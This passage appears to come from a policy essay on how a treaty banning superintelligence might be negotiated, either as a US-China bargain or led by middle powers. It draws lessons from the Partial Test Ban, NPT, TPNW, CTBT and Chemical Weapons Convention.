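A bargain between the two leading AI states would deal first with the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and would need only two signatures. It might grow out of the incident channel. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from June 1963, less than two months before the Partial Test Ban, although the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October did much to bring about both. No AI incident has frightened the governments of the two leading AI states nearly as much.

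The bargain would also need a definition of what it forbids, a way for each side to check the other, and an agreement on chips. Negotiations could stall over any of these. Even if they succeeded, the deal might never expand beyond the United States and China. Once the two had a working arrangement, they would have little reason to reopen it to include India, and each new member would bring demands for money, inspections of the leading countries or a seat on the council.

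The Partial Test Ban shows one way to reduce that danger. The three countries that drafted it wrote the rule for "each of the Parties" and opened the treaty to every state three days after they signed it. More than a hundred others signed, though France and China refused. If a US-China text were written the same way, other countries could join without a new negotiation, but they would have to accept the text as it stood. In the NPT talks, the superpowers brought their draft to a committee before anybody signed, so other states were able to add an article on disarmament. African and Caribbean governments, which have asked to help write the rules, would do better with that procedure, even though it takes longer.

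### Starting with the middle powers

Alternatively, states without frontier AI could write an equal ban and use it to press the states that lead in AI. Procedure would not stop them, since they would not have to wait for Trump and could decide by vote. The TPNW's negotiators finished in months once they had agreed to do that. British lawmakers have already asked their government to form a coalition of the willing during its G20 presidency in 2027.

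This sequence lacks governments that want it. None of the 20 states behind the September call asked for a ban, and they are not obvious candidates to defy Washington. Eleven of them belong to NATO, including the Netherlands, the only country to vote against the TPNW. Singapore, the only one to abstain, also signed the call. These governments are willing to request testing and verification while the American president objects to international control. Joining a prohibition aimed at American companies would be a much larger step, and Washington could respond by withholding chips, models or military help.

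Their leverage is also weaker than it looks. The Netherlands could in theory stop ASML from selling its lithography machines to chipmakers that supply the leaders, but the most advanced machines depend on light sources made in California. Dutch governments have restricted ASML's sales to China at Washington's urging and have never used the company against the United States.

Drafters would also face a difficult choice about when the ban takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named states. Several, including the United States and China, have not done so, and after thirty years the treaty is still not in force. The TPNW avoided this problem by requiring ratification by any 50 states, but it binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons. If an AI ban required ratification by named states, including the two leaders in AI, either leader could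 stop it from taking effect. If it required ratification by any set number of states, it could take effect quickly, but its members would accept its burdens while the two leaders carried on developing AI.

They might still consider it worth doing because it would produce a treaty text. Negotiators in Geneva spent years on the CWC while the superpowers were still making chemical weapons. When Washington and Moscow decided they could do without these weapons, a detailed draft and a forum already existed, and other states were well placed to object to the proposed 500 tonnes. If the two governments had started from nothing in 1990, they might have written those 500 tonnes into the treaty.

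The governments behind the September call could do similar work on AI without first agreeing to a ban. They could settle a definition of superintelligence, test ways of inspecting data centres on their own territory, and decide which threshold should trigger a meeting. Dutch, German and Singaporean officials could begin next year. If an accident or a shrinking lead later led the United States and China to negotiate, they could still write their own text, but they would have to explain to everyone else why they had ignored the text already prepared.
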